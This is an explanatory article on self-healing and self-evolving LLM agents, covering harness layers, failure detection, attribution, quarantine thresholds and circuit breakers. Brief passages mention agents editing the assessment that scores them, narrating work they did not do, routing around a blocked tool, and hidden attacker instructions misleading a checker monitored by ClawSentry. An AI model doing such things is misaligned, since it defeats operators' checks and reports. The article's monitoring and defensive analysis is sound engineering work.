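# Self-healing and self-evolving AI agents: automatic quarantine and gated self-modification

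## What a deployed agent can change about itself

Self-healing and self-evolving AI agents are programs that run on a large language model, detect some of their own failures, recover from them, and rewrite parts of their own instructions and code. A language model alone only produces text, and it becomes an agent when software around it lets it act through tools, for example to query a database or send a payment. A deployed agent does this on real tasks, often on a schedule and without a person watching, so an overnight fault may go unnoticed until morning. Developers have begun to automate the work an engineer would otherwise do: noticing the fault, taking the agent out of service, repairing it, and changing its instructions to keep the fault from recurring. Most of the evidence on how well this works dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from preprints and product documentation.

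### The model and its harness

Engineers call everything around the model the harness: prompts, rules, skills, memory, tools and control code. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) define the harness as the software and configuration that govern a model's execution in a task environment, and list seven functions, from the loop that starts and stops the work to the permissions and logs. Usage has not settled, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) presents its description as a synthesis of patterns in current systems rather than a closed definition.

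An agent's harness can matter more than the choice of model. Wei and colleagues reproduce results for HarnessOpt, a method that revises an agent's runtime code, on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 29.9% of the tasks in its starting harness and 76.5% after HarnessOpt improved the harness's spreadsheet previews, output checks and recovery from tool failures. The larger GPT-5.5 solved 37.4% in the starting harness. The comparison covers only one benchmark and does not hold cost equal, but it explains why developers want agents to work on their own harnesses.

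An invented example is an agent that processes supplier invoices for a mid-sized company every night. It reads the supplier, amount and due date from each invoice that arrived during the day, matches the invoices to purchase orders and schedules the payments. It has a skill for reading invoices and a rule that payments above 5,000 euros need a person's approval. The agent's model belongs to an outside vendor, and the company accesses it over the internet.

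### Five layers, from memory to weights

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) treats prompts, tools, memory, skills and code as editable state around a model whose weights stay fixed. An agent might change any of these or the weights themselves, and the changes can be roughly ordered from easiest to hardest to undo.

**Memory** holds facts, past outcomes and preferences, such as a note that a certain supplier sends its credit notes on the last day of the month. The agent normally writes it. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, people write the instruction files and the agent keeps its own notes on corrections and preferences, which it does by default in local sessions. The notes are plain text files that belong to one project on one machine. At the start of a session, the agent loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index, whichever comes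 first. A bad note therefore has limited effect, and a person can delete it. Deleting the note is not enough once the agent has built something from it, so Wei and colleagues want recovery to cover derived skills and caches too.

**Skills** are stored procedures, usually text files with optional scripts, that the agent loads for a class of tasks. A change to an invoice-reading skill affects how the agent handles every invoice but nothing else it does. People write skills, and increasingly agents do too. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, saves new skills with its own tool, and according to Nous Research's *Skills System*, those writes need approval only if the operator has turned on that step. Teams often keep skills in a shared folder, and Nous Research warns that such a folder does not itself block writes. If the agent's process has permission to write there, it can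 edit or delete files that other tools may use. Restoring the old text is easy, but finding everyone who has worked from the new text takes longer.

**Operating rules** are the standing instructions for all of an agent's work, such as its limits, its priorities and its identity file. People normally write them. A Claude Code rules file can cover one project, one user's projects, or every user on a company's machines. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack, gives the agent more freedom. OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md*, a template for the rules file, instructs the agent to keep a second file, SOUL.md, up to date. That file "defines identity, tone, and boundaries". The agent must tell the user if it changes SOUL.md, but the template does not require it to ask first. An operator can write a stricter template. OpenClaw's *agent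 workspace* recommends a private repository under version control, which would allow such edits to be undone. The repository would hold the rules and memory files but not the credentials or session transcripts, which are stored outside the workspace folder.

A model may also fail to follow a written rule. Anthropic describes its rules files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the model will comply. To block an action whatever the model decides, an operator needs a hook (a command that the surrounding software runs at a fixed point) or a locked setting. If the 5,000-euro rule were only a sentence in a text file, the model could ignore it, whereas a limit in the payment software would still hold.

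**Control code** runs the agent's loop. It determines what information the model sees at each step, which tools the model can call, what is kept when the conversation grows long, and when a task counts as finished (*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, 2026). Engineers still write most of it. Agents write scripts and small tools for themselves, but in the setup *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes, the human-designed harness controls which of these may run, persist or enter later workflows. Some research agents also rewrite their own control code. An edit to control code can break components nobody changed because, as Wei and colleagues note, a change to shared context, scheduling or recovery alters those components' inputs. An engineer can revert the edit in seconds but may then spend days tracing which later failures it caused.

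**Model weights** are the learned numbers inside the model. The model's developer normally controls them, and a customer who uses the model through the vendor's interface usually cannot change them. New weights affect everything the agent does, as well as every other agent running on the same version. Reverting requires an earlier version, and deciding whether to revert is harder still. People can compare two versions of a text file line by line, but Wei and colleagues observe that tracing a difference in behaviour to a change of weights can take additional controlled experiments.

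An agent could in principle also change the test that judges a proposed edit and the procedure that produces edits. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) includes both in "mutable scope", its term for the range of things a system can modify. Wei and colleagues exclude the test by definition. In their scheme, the agent may revise its internal checks but never the final assessment that scores it. An agent that could edit that assessment could pass by making it easier.

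### When a repair becomes a lasting change

Self-healing means detecting a fault and restoring working behaviour without a person doing the repair. Self-evolution means a lasting change that an agent makes to its own harness or model from its experience. Wei and colleagues set two conditions for self-evolution of the harness. First, the system must use feedback from its own runs to construct or select revisions, and keep the mechanism for making more. Second, it must store the accepted revisions and load them in a later run. Learning a reusable procedure can qualify, but adding lines to a log under fixed rules does not. Their definition does not require a revision to help, and they reserve "self-improvement" for a gain shown by comparison.

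*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) instead defines these agents by their autonomy. Engineers choose the data and schedule the updates in an ordinary training pipeline, while a self-evolving agent learns continuously from its own interactions. This definition excludes much of what Wei and colleagues would include, since they allow a person to approve every revision. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, reports a taxonomy that makes the person's role explicit. In a human-in-the-loop system, people review each update. In a human-on-the-loop system, updates run automatically while people keep oversight and control of deployment. A closed-loop system runs without people.

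The step from healing to evolving can be small. An agent that gets past a supplier database timeout by splitting its request in two has healed. If it then saves "always split requests" as a skill, it has evolved, and it will keep splitting requests after someone fixes the database. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of agents it runs, describes them installing tools they need, fixing bugs and documenting what they learn as one continuous activity. Wei and colleagues warn that temporary workarounds can become standing rules this way, and that one team's workaround can spread to another team with different permissions. They argue this from how the systems work and do not measure how often it happens.

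Saving the fix can still reduce an agent's running costs. In one public demonstration that Wei and colleagues examine, OpenAI's coding agent Codex built its own tools for a series of similar spreadsheets. The first task took about 16% more tokens (the units of text by which vendors bill) and 55% more time than it did without tool-building. From the second task on, the cumulative token count was lower with tool-building, and after five tasks the saving was about 110,000 tokens. Two sets of figures in the demonstration disagree about the first task, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

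A stronger claim often made about these systems is that each round of change makes the agent better at making the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving only if a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. An agent that rewrites an invoice skill under a fixed procedure does not meet this requirement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

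### Fault tolerance and the self-rewriting program

Self-healing in agents descends from work on keeping large computer systems running. In 2001 IBM began a programme called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the body without conscious effort. Systems were growing too complex for administrators to manage by hand, so IBM wanted people to set general policies and machines to handle the rest. The four properties it sought were self-configuration, self-healing, self-optimisation and self-protection. The usual design was a control loop that monitored the system through sensors, analysed the readings, planned a response and executed it. An agent that reads its own error log, diagnoses the fault, drafts a fix and applies it follows the same loop, but a language model does the analysis and planning that engineers once had to program in advance.

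Crash-only software, which George Candea and Armando Fox proposed in 2003, is a simpler approach. A program handles failure by restarting, without elaborate recovery code that could itself fail. A year later, Candea and colleagues tested microreboots, which restart only the faulty component, on an internet auction application. Microreboots fixed most of the failures that a full reboot fixed, and they cut recovery time and lost work by about a factor of ten.

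Restarting a program can fix a fault in its running state, but not one in what it reads back from storage. This is a problem for agents, which rely on stored files. According to the OpenClaw template, the agent is "a fresh instance each session" and its continuity lives in its files. The agent therefore restarts every session, but if the error is in a skill or a rule, the new instance loads it again.

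Self-evolving agents descend from programs that rewrite themselves. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which he described in 1983, revised its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which has a much stricter condition for changing itself. It carries a formal description of itself, its surroundings and its goal, and it rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the change would serve that goal.

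Current agents cannot meet this condition, because nobody can write down axioms for how suppliers will lay out their invoices or how a language model will read them. Later systems replace proof with testing. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each self-modification empirically and keeps an archive of diverse agents, so that a promising variant can develop further even if it is not the current best. Testing gives a weaker guarantee, because a passed test supports a claim only about tasks like those in the test, while a proof holds wherever its axioms do. *CARE* notes that when the model that generates a change and the model that evaluates it share a bias, the loop can reinforce existing errors, and that results from running code are more direct evidence than a model's judgment.

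### One failure in the invoice agent, from fault to return

One Monday a supplier of the invented company switches its invoices from the English number format to the continental one, so twelve hundred and fifty euros appears as 1.250,00 instead of 1,250.00. Following its skill, the agent treats the full stop as the decimal point and reads the total as 1.25 euros. The control code compares each total with the purchase order, finds a mismatch and records a failure. Without that comparison, this would have been a silent failure, a wrong answer returned as if it were right. An invoice for 12.400,00 euros would have gone through as 12.40, far below the 5,000-euro limit, and nobody would have had a reason to look at it.

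The company's limit is three failures in a night, and the agent has failed on each of the supplier's three invoices. After the third failure, the control code quarantines the agent. The scheduler stops starting it, unpaid invoices wait in a queue, and the finance department gets a message. Software circuit breakers use the same idea, blocking calls after repeated failures and later letting a trial call through.

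Repair begins with the trajectories, which record the agent's steps, tool calls and results on each invoice. A diagnostic run, which can read these records but cannot make payments, finds that all three failures involve the same number format. When it rereads the invoices with the comma as the decimal mark, the totals match the purchase orders. This resolves the three failures, but the skill still contains the old instruction, so the supplier's next invoice would fail the same way.

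The diagnostic run therefore proposes changing the skill so that, before reading a total, the agent works out the number format by checking which reading makes the line items add up. It could instead have proposed loosening the comparison with the purchase order, which would also have brought the failure count to zero. Since the failure count would be the same for both proposals, the change has to pass a gate, which is a check made before a proposal takes effect. This gate is a replay, in which the agent processes the same past invoices with the old skill and the new one, including some invoices that were not used in the diagnostic run. The new version must correctly read the three failed invoices and every invoice that the old version read correctly. The company accepts a change to the skill on these results alone, but a change to the purchase-order check or to the 5,000-euro rule would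 go to a person for review.

The new skill passes, and the control code stores it with a record of the failures that prompted it. The agent then handles a trial batch of five invoices. All five totals match, the failure count resets to zero, and the nightly schedule resumes. The old version stays in storage in case the new one has to be removed.

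## Detecting that an agent has failed

The control code quarantined the invoice agent only because it could compare each total with a purchase order. Agents that summarise documents or answer customers rarely produce output that can be checked against a known figure, so their operators have to decide what counts as a failure and what evidence could reveal one.

### Errors, symptoms and silent failures

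Explicit errors are the easiest signals to count. The surrounding software receives an error, and can record it without any judgment, when a tool raises an exception, a call runs past its time limit, or the agent passes an argument that the tool cannot accept, such as a date in the amount field. But an error does not always mean that the task failed. If an agent gets a timeout, waits and succeeds on the second attempt, a simple error counter would still treat it like an agent that gave up.

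Implicit signals of failure come from the run itself. The agent may repeatedly call the same tool with the same arguments, or keep working while the state of the task stays the same. Its sources may contradict each other, as when the supplier database lists an invoice as paid but the bank shows no transfer. A verifier, which is a separate check on the result, may reject the output. Someone has to set a rule for when such a pattern counts as a failure, because an agent waiting for a slow server also repeats itself.

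A silent failure gives no signal at all. The following ratio measures how common such failures are:

silent failure rate = wrong outputs returned undetected ÷ all completed outputs

Suppose the invoice agent completes 400 invoices in a month, its log shows 4 errors, and a later audit finds 12 wrong totals that no check had flagged. The silent failure rate is 12 ÷ 400, or 3%. A new check that caught 8 of those 12 would cut the rate to about 1%. It would also triple the number of logged errors, from 4 to 12, so an operator who watched only the log would conclude that the agent had become worse.

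Silent failures are errors that do not appear in the log, so the operator cannot use the log to measure how often they occur. The operator has to check a random sample of outputs by some independent means, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a person checks 100 outputs and finds none wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz describes an agent that works through his own task queue in Gmail. Its recorded error rate was zero for six weeks, then rose to 15% and later to 34%. He attributes the rise to a software fix that exposed previously hidden failures. Before the fix, 21 email threads sat in an error state, the oldest for 18 days, and 112 recoveries had required hand-written database commands. The software now reports a failure immediately and retries the task four times before setting it aside. This is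 one operator's report on one system, and it gives no task counts and no figure for wrong answers that passed as right, so the 34% covers only recorded errors.

### Checking the output and the outside world

The detector that needs the least computation is a deterministic check of the output against a contract or schema, which specifies the fields, types and ranges that a valid output must have. Ordinary code runs the check in milliseconds. It would catch an invoice with no due date but miss an incorrect total of 1.25 euros, because 1.25 is a valid amount.

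*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes several stronger checks for networks of agents with different owners. If a task has an exact answer, such as sorting a list, the agent's service submits a proof with its output, and software verifies the proof. If it has no exact answer, several services do the task independently and the software compares their results. For example, the software might require two of three services to choose the same label, or the standard deviation of three numerical estimates to be within 5% of their mean. A person checks subjective work, such as a strategy document.

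Agreement between services is weak evidence if they share a mistake. Three copies of the invoice agent with the same faulty skill would all read 1.25 euros. Ruan and Zhang include this case in their list of faults and suggest that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer may point to an unclear task description.

Confirmation from the outside system can reveal differences between what an agent reports and what it did. In Tunguz's system, the model produces only a short structured instruction with an action, a reason and a confidence score. Ordinary code then performs the write, and a separate component rereads the record to confirm it. This catches a write that never happened or that changed the wrong record. It does not catch a wrong value that the code wrote as instructed. For example, a bank would confirm a payment of 1.25 euros even if that amount was wrong. Tunguz adds that a person still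 has to notice when a model "narrates instead of working". A model that only describes its work may never issue an instruction, so the software would have nothing to confirm.

### Rules for loops

An agent in a loop can spend a night's budget without raising an error, so some monitors count calls. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, describe an open-source security monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they run and can allow, defer or block them. Its default rules react to any of three rates:

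- 10 or more calls to one tool within 5 seconds
- 20 or more calls to one tool within 60 seconds
- 60 or more calls in total within 60 seconds

These rules feed one component of a risk score rather than stopping the agent directly. The five-second burst sets that component to 2, and the slower rates set it to at least 1. In ClawSentry's high-security preset, the component has a weight of 0.25, and the score counts as medium risk at 0.50 and high risk at 1.20. With no other sign of danger, the burst scores 0.50, just enough for medium risk, and the slower rates score 0.25.

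The rules were designed for hijacked agents, and they count calls regardless of whether the agent is repeating itself. An invoice agent that opens 25 different invoices in a minute triggers the second rule while doing its job. An agent that retries the same failing call every ten seconds makes six calls a minute and triggers none of them. A limit on the whole task would catch this loop. AgentCity's default limits are 40 tool calls per agent per task and 120 messages per step of the larger job. The 40-call limit would end the loop after just under seven minutes, but it would also stop a legitimate task that needed 50 calls.

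A better loop detector would compare each call's tool, arguments and result with those of earlier calls. An exact comparison would miss repeated calls that are worded slightly differently. ClawSentry addresses a related problem, recognizing actions it has already blocked. It reduces each call to its intended effect and target, so deleting a file by command and deleting it by script count as the same action. In a test on 60 attack cases, attacks succeeded 12.73% of the time with the full monitor and 19.30% without its memory of blocked actions. This supports the method against attackers, but a stuck agent might behave differently. Even a perfect repetition detector would miss an agent that tries something new each time without making progress. Detecting that failure requires a measure of progress, such as the number of invoices still unpaid.

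### Departures from normal behaviour

Some detectors compare an agent's current behavior with its past behavior. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The operator sets the limit at three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds raises an alert because it is 80 above normal. A harmful fault that changed the response time by only 30 milliseconds would not raise an alert.

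AgentCity detects a failing agent by comparing its current output with its recent ones. An embedding model turns each output into a list of 3,072 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector averages these lists over the agent's last 20 completed tasks, measures how far the current output lies from that average, and divides the distance by the standard deviation of the agent's past outputs. If the score exceeds 2 and a second embedding model from another company confirms the result, the system freezes the agent until a person has reviewed it. Scoring starts only after the agent has completed five tasks.

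Ruan and Zhang describe the score as deviation from the agent's mandate, but the formula uses only the agent's recent outputs. If an agent has done the wrong job for 20 tasks, that job becomes its baseline. A supplier's first invoice in Polish, however, might look abnormal even if the agent reads it correctly. The number-format error would probably pass, since a payment record for 1.25 euros looks much like one for 1,250 euros.

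### A second model as judge

A second language model can assess what a schema can't check, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question, but it can miss bad work and reject good work. Wang and colleagues had two models review 101 skill packages, 48 of them malicious. One model identified all 48 but wrongly rejected 4 of the 53 clean packages. The other identified 43 of the malicious packages and wrongly rejected 3 clean ones.

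Running a model on every action is expensive, so ClawSentry applies fixed rules first and sends only unclear cases to a model. Over 8,310 recorded actions, it made 1,150 requests to a reviewing model, or 13.8 per 100 actions. No model checks the actions that the rules clear, so this approach relies on the rules being right about them.

Tunguz advises "never ask the agent to grade its own homework" and keeps the component that does the work separate from the one that checks it. The two may still run on the same model, in which case they share the bias that *CARE* warns about. The checker also reads the material that misled the agent, including any instructions an attacker hid there. ClawSentry limits the damage by giving its investigating reviewers read-only tools, so a deceived reviewer can return a bad verdict but cannot change files.

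### How often a healthy agent raises an alarm

Every detector with a threshold sometimes flags normal work, and long runs give it many opportunities. AgentCity's limit of two standard deviations accepts a false positive rate of about 2.28%, the share of a bell curve that lies above that point. If that rate applied to each step independently, the probability of at least one false alarm in a healthy 100-step run would be

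1 − (1 − 0.0228)^100 ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. Raising the limit to three standard deviations would lower this to about 13%, and reaching 5% would take about 3.3. Each increase also lets more real faults through.

AgentCity's second scorer should reduce false alarms. If the two scorers erred independently, both would flag the same normal step only about 0.05% of the time, and about 5% of healthy 100-step runs would raise an alarm. But both score the same text and will tend to flag the same outputs, so the share of healthy runs that raise an alarm should fall between 5% and 90%. Steps within a run also resemble each other, which concentrates false alarms in fewer runs. Ruan and Zhang have not measured the false-alarm rate. The 2.28% figure assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and they plan to test that assumption and to set the limit from observed scores if it fails.

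Because real faults are rare, alarms are harder to interpret. Suppose one step in 100 is wrong and the detector catches 80% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 steps, it would find 80 faults and raise about 226 false alarms, so roughly three in four alarms would be false. Staff who see that many false alarms every day will soon stop reading the alarms.

An operator can set an alarm threshold by working back from the number of false alarms that staff can handle. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) does this for network monitoring. Its detectors produced 1,565,596 scores in 337 minutes, or about 4,650 a minute. Keeping to one alert a minute meant flagging only scores with a probability below about 0.0002 under normal conditions. The thresholds chosen earlier by rule of thumb, 0.003 and 0.02, were roughly 10 and 100 times too large. An agent that takes 5,000 steps a night would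 also need a threshold of 0.0002 to average one false alarm a night. The steps need not be independent, because the calculation concerns only the average number of alarms.

Another option is to wait for more than one alarm. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), a study of robots, rejects labelling a robot as hostile after a single unusual action because that would flag too many normal robots. If the threshold is loose, however, waiting still leaves many false positives. With a false-alarm rate of 2.28% per independent step, about 40% of healthy 100-step runs would raise three or more false alarms.

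### Finding the step that caused the failure

An alarm often goes off well after the mistake. Attribution means tracing a failure back to the step, component or skill that caused it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. For the invoice agent, this is the step where it read the full stop as a decimal point, which later made the comparison with the purchase order fail.

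Researchers usually report two measures. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method picks exactly the right step. Agent accuracy, used for systems of several cooperating agents, is the share in which the method picks the right agent. This is easier because one agent may act many times in a run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient step accuracy that accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the right one.

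Two studies from 2025 shaped the field. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* sorted failures into types, using a taxonomy called MAST. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, with a benchmark called Who&When. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a set of 184 failed runs by two agent systems, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the decisive error marked in each run. The simplest method from this period, all-at-once, gives a model the whole log and asks it to identify the responsible step.

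Later tests show that method works poorly on long runs. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a version of all-at-once found the right step in 1.98% to 3.63% of failures in the AgentErrata dataset. AgentScope, the paper's own method, analyses the structure of the run and reached 28.38% to 31.35%. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested a small model on Who&When and measured how many steps its answers were from the mistake. Most were within five steps on the automatically generated systems, but many were more than 30 steps away on the hand-built ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found step accuracy markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it compared.

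Other methods learn from labelled failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple statistical model on the words and character sequences in each record of a run. By comparing records from the same failed run, the model learns to rank the record containing the mistake above the others, including later ones that repeat its symptoms. It then classifies the type of error from the top-ranked record alone. On the benchmark with inserted errors, this gave the right agent, step and error type in 77.47% of cases, against 69.28% when the classifier read the whole run. The method takes about 9 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026), an earlier method also designed for speed, took 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model.

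The table gives the share of failed runs in which each method ranked the right step first. ASCon is another 2026 method that learns from labelled failures.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | RecordRoute | ASCon | Best untrained language model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257, with inserted errors | 88.5% | 77.1% | 62.3% | 31.1% |
| TraceElephant | 218, natural failures | 27.1% | 18.8% | 23.9% | 8.7% |
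| CatchBench | 126, natural failures | 37.5% | 34.9% | 19.8% | 11.9% |

The language models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the table does not show what the largest models of 2026 could do. Even so, the drop from inserted to natural failures is large. Part of the drop comes from length, since runs average about 6 records in Who&When Pro and 27 in TraceElephant. The inserted errors may also be recognisable by their style. RecordRoute still found 86.75% of them after the content words were masked and the task description was removed, which suggests that it does not need the meaning of the text to find the mistake.

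RecordRoute will probably be less accurate on a new kind of agent. When Duan and colleagues left each agent framework out of the training data in turn, it found the right step in 49.03% of runs overall, slightly below the 49.38% achieved by always choosing the last step. An operator could label their own agent's failures for training, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such labels are costly and often ambiguous, because identifying the decisive step may take an expert.

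Repairing an agent also requires identifying which part to change. If the log records the skill and version in use at each step, locating the step where the mistake occurred also identifies the skill. AgentCity's design also uses the type of signal, attributing timeouts to the service that ran the task and abnormal behaviour to the agent. This can mislead, because a skill that requests too much data at once could also cause a timeout. On CatchBench, RecordRoute ranked the correct step among its top three in 77.78% of runs, about twice as often as it ranked that step first. A repair process would therefore do better to test several candidates than to rewrite whichever skill was in use at the top-ranked step.

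## Taking an agent out of service after repeated failures

A single failure, such as one caused by a slow server or an unreadable scan from a supplier, rarely justifies stopping an agent. Operators therefore set a rule that quarantines the agent after a certain number of failures within a given number of runs or period of time. Engineers wrote most of these rules for servers and telephone exchanges before language models existed, and agent products now apply them with few changes.

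### Failures in a row

Several agent products count consecutive failures, as follows:

1. The software sets the count to zero when the agent enters service.
2. After each run, it adds one if the run failed and returns the count to zero if the run succeeded.
3. When the count reaches a limit k, the software stops starting new runs and notifies someone.

One success erases the whole streak, so how long the rule takes depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, and let E(k) be the average number of runs until k failures in a row. The agent must first fail k − 1 times in a row, which takes E(k−1) runs on average, and then run once more. With probability p that run fails too and the count reaches k. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the wait begins again, so

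E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(k)

Starting from E(0) = 0, this works out to

E(k) = (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p)p^k)

A limit on consecutive failures stops a broken agent quickly but can take months to stop one that fails intermittently. Suppose the company counted each invoice as a run and set the limit at three failures in a row. The invoice agent handles 400 invoices a month, or about 20 each working night. If it failed on 90% of them, it would reach the limit after 3.7 invoices on average. If it failed on half, it would take 14, still within the first night. At a 20% failure rate, the average is 155 invoices, or about eight nights, and 31 of those invoices would have failed. At 5%, the average is 8,420 invoices, or about 21 months.

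The result also depends on what counts as a run. If the company counted each night as a run instead of each invoice, an agent that failed on one night in five would stay in service for 155 nights on average. Even an agent that failed every night would stay in service for three nights.

The software can count only the failures it detects, and an undetected failure resets the count just as a success does. Suppose the agent misreads 90% of its invoices but the check catches only half of the errors. The recorded failure rate is then 45%, and the average number of invoices processed before the agent is taken out of service rises from 3.7 to 18. By then the agent has returned about eight undetected wrong results.

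### Failures within a window

A window rule stops an agent based on its failure rate over recent runs. The software keeps the results of the last n runs, replacing the oldest with each new one, and stops the agent if at least m of them are failures. A success does not clear the window, so each failure counts until n more runs have finished. The software should wait for a minimum number of results before it acts, since one failure in the first two runs is already a 50% failure rate.

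The invented company uses a simpler version. It takes an agent out of service after three failures in one night, and restarts the count the next evening. The failures don't have to be consecutive, which could have mattered on the Monday when the supplier changed its number format. If invoices from other suppliers had arrived between the three that failed, each correct reading would have reset a count of consecutive failures, and the agent would have stayed in service.

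Three failures in a night is a strict limit, however. With 20 invoices a night, an agent that fails on 1% of them would reach it about once in 1,000 nights, and one that fails on 5% about every 13 nights. A company willing to tolerate a 5% failure rate could raise the limit to five. The table shows the average time until that rule, or a rule of three failures in a row, stops the agent.

| Chance that an invoice fails | Three failures in a row | Five failures in one night |
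|---|---|---|
| 5% | 421 nights | 389 nights |
| 20% | 7.8 nights | 2.7 nights |
| 50% | 14 invoices | 10 invoices |
| 90% | 3.7 invoices | 5.6 invoices |

The two rules take about equally long to remove an agent that fails 5% of the time. At a 20% failure rate, the nightly count removes the agent almost three times sooner, but it allows about two more failed invoices when the agent is almost completely broken. A sliding window of 20 invoices would act somewhat sooner than the nightly count because it would also include clusters of failures that span two nights. An operator can run a consecutive counter and a window side by side.

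### Failures with a shared cause

This arithmetic assumes failures are independent, but often they are not. Suppose the invoice agent makes no mistakes, but the purchase-order database is down on one night in 20, and every invoice fails on those nights. The average failure rate is still 5%, but the consecutive counter would stop the agent on the first bad night, which comes after 20 nights on average instead of 421.

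If an agent fails because its database is down, stopping it may still be sensible, since it can do no useful work without the database. But the agent has no fault to repair, and a diagnostic run that looks for one in its skills could propose a harmful change. If 30 agents depend on the same database, all 30 stop on the same night, and a person may have to return each one to service by hand. When many agents stop together, the operator should first check what they share.

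Developers can reduce the problem by sorting failures before they count them. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends doing this at the point of failure. Waiting briefly and retrying will probably resolve a temporary outage or a model vendor's rate limit. An authentication error, an invalid input or a denied permission will recur however often the agent tries, so the software could stop the task after the first such failure instead of waiting for a third.

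Hermes Agent handles some failures with outside causes separately. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, if a network error prevents a recurring job from reaching the model, the scheduler retries it after 5, 15 and 30 minutes before returning to the normal schedule. Retrying is safe because an agent that never reached its model cannot have acted. If a subscription provider reports that the usage limit has been reached and when it will reset, and no other provider is available, the scheduler holds the job until then. Otherwise, a job due every few minutes would keep failing for hours and send an alert each time.

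### Restart limits and growing delays

Some rules count restarts instead of failed runs. Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has a standard library called OTP in which processes known as supervisors restart other processes when they crash. The programmer sets a maximum number of restarts and a period in seconds. The supervisor then follows these steps:

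1. When a process crashes, record the time and restart it.
2. Discard any recorded restart older than the period.
3. If the number of remaining restarts exceeds the maximum, stop all the processes under this supervisor, and then stop the supervisor too.
4. Leave it to the supervisor one level up to restart the whole group or to stop as well.

This count falls only with time, regardless of how much work the process completes. With a limit of three restarts a minute, a process that crashed once an hour would never reach the limit, even if it never finished a task. Escalating to a higher level helps when the fault lies in something the whole group shares, because a wider restart may clear it.

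Increasing the delay after each failure keeps the agent in service but makes it try less often. According to OpenClaw's *cron*, a recurring job waits 30 seconds after the first error, then 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes after further consecutive errors. If the delay stays at an hour after that, a broken job due every minute would make fewer than 30 attempts in a day instead of 1,440. The normal schedule resumes after the next successful run.

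Delays create a problem of their own when many agents fail at once. If they all wait exactly one minute, they all return together and may overload the service again. AWS therefore recommends exponential backoff with full jitter, in which the software doubles the maximum delay after each failure and picks a random wait below it:

wait = random number between 0 and min(cap, base × 2^attempt)

Cloudflare hosts agents on its network. One example in its documentation schedules a report with at most three attempts, a base delay of one second and a maximum delay of 30 seconds. Another example does not retry after an error showing that the request itself was invalid.

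### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker sits between a caller and the service it calls. It has three states:

- **Closed.** Calls pass through, and the breaker counts failures by one of the rules above. When the count reaches the threshold, the breaker opens.
- **Open.** The breaker returns an error immediately, without making the call. After a set time it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open.** The breaker lets a limited number of trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes and the count returns to zero. If they fail, it opens again and the timer restarts.

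The names follow electrical usage, in which current flows through a closed circuit. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, describes two benefits engineers expect from the software version: failing early saves resources that other work may need, and a system can continue without an optional part. For example, if the invoice agent's currency-conversion tool were down, the agent could still process the invoices in euros.

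When a tool call fails, an ordinary program can only follow the error handling in its code, but an agent may look for another way to finish the task, perhaps by writing a script that queries the database directly. A breaker on one tool therefore works only if it covers every route the agent has to the service behind that tool.

### Default settings in agent products

Airtop, a company whose agents carry out tasks on websites and online services, pauses an agent after three consecutive failed runs by default, though the owner can change the limit for each agent. Only automated runs count, which are those started by a schedule, an event in a connected application or another program. A successful run resets the count. Re-enabling the agent also resets the count, even if nobody has fixed the fault, so a broken agent gets three more runs each time.

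Airtop does not count cancelled runs, faults on its own platform, or failures that only the user can fix, such as a website that needs a fresh login. An agent waiting for that login could fail every night without reaching the limit, although its owner would receive notifications. Failures that occur before a run starts do count, but do not appear in the run history. An owner may therefore find an agent paused with fewer than three failed runs on record, and a banner on the agent's page explains the difference.

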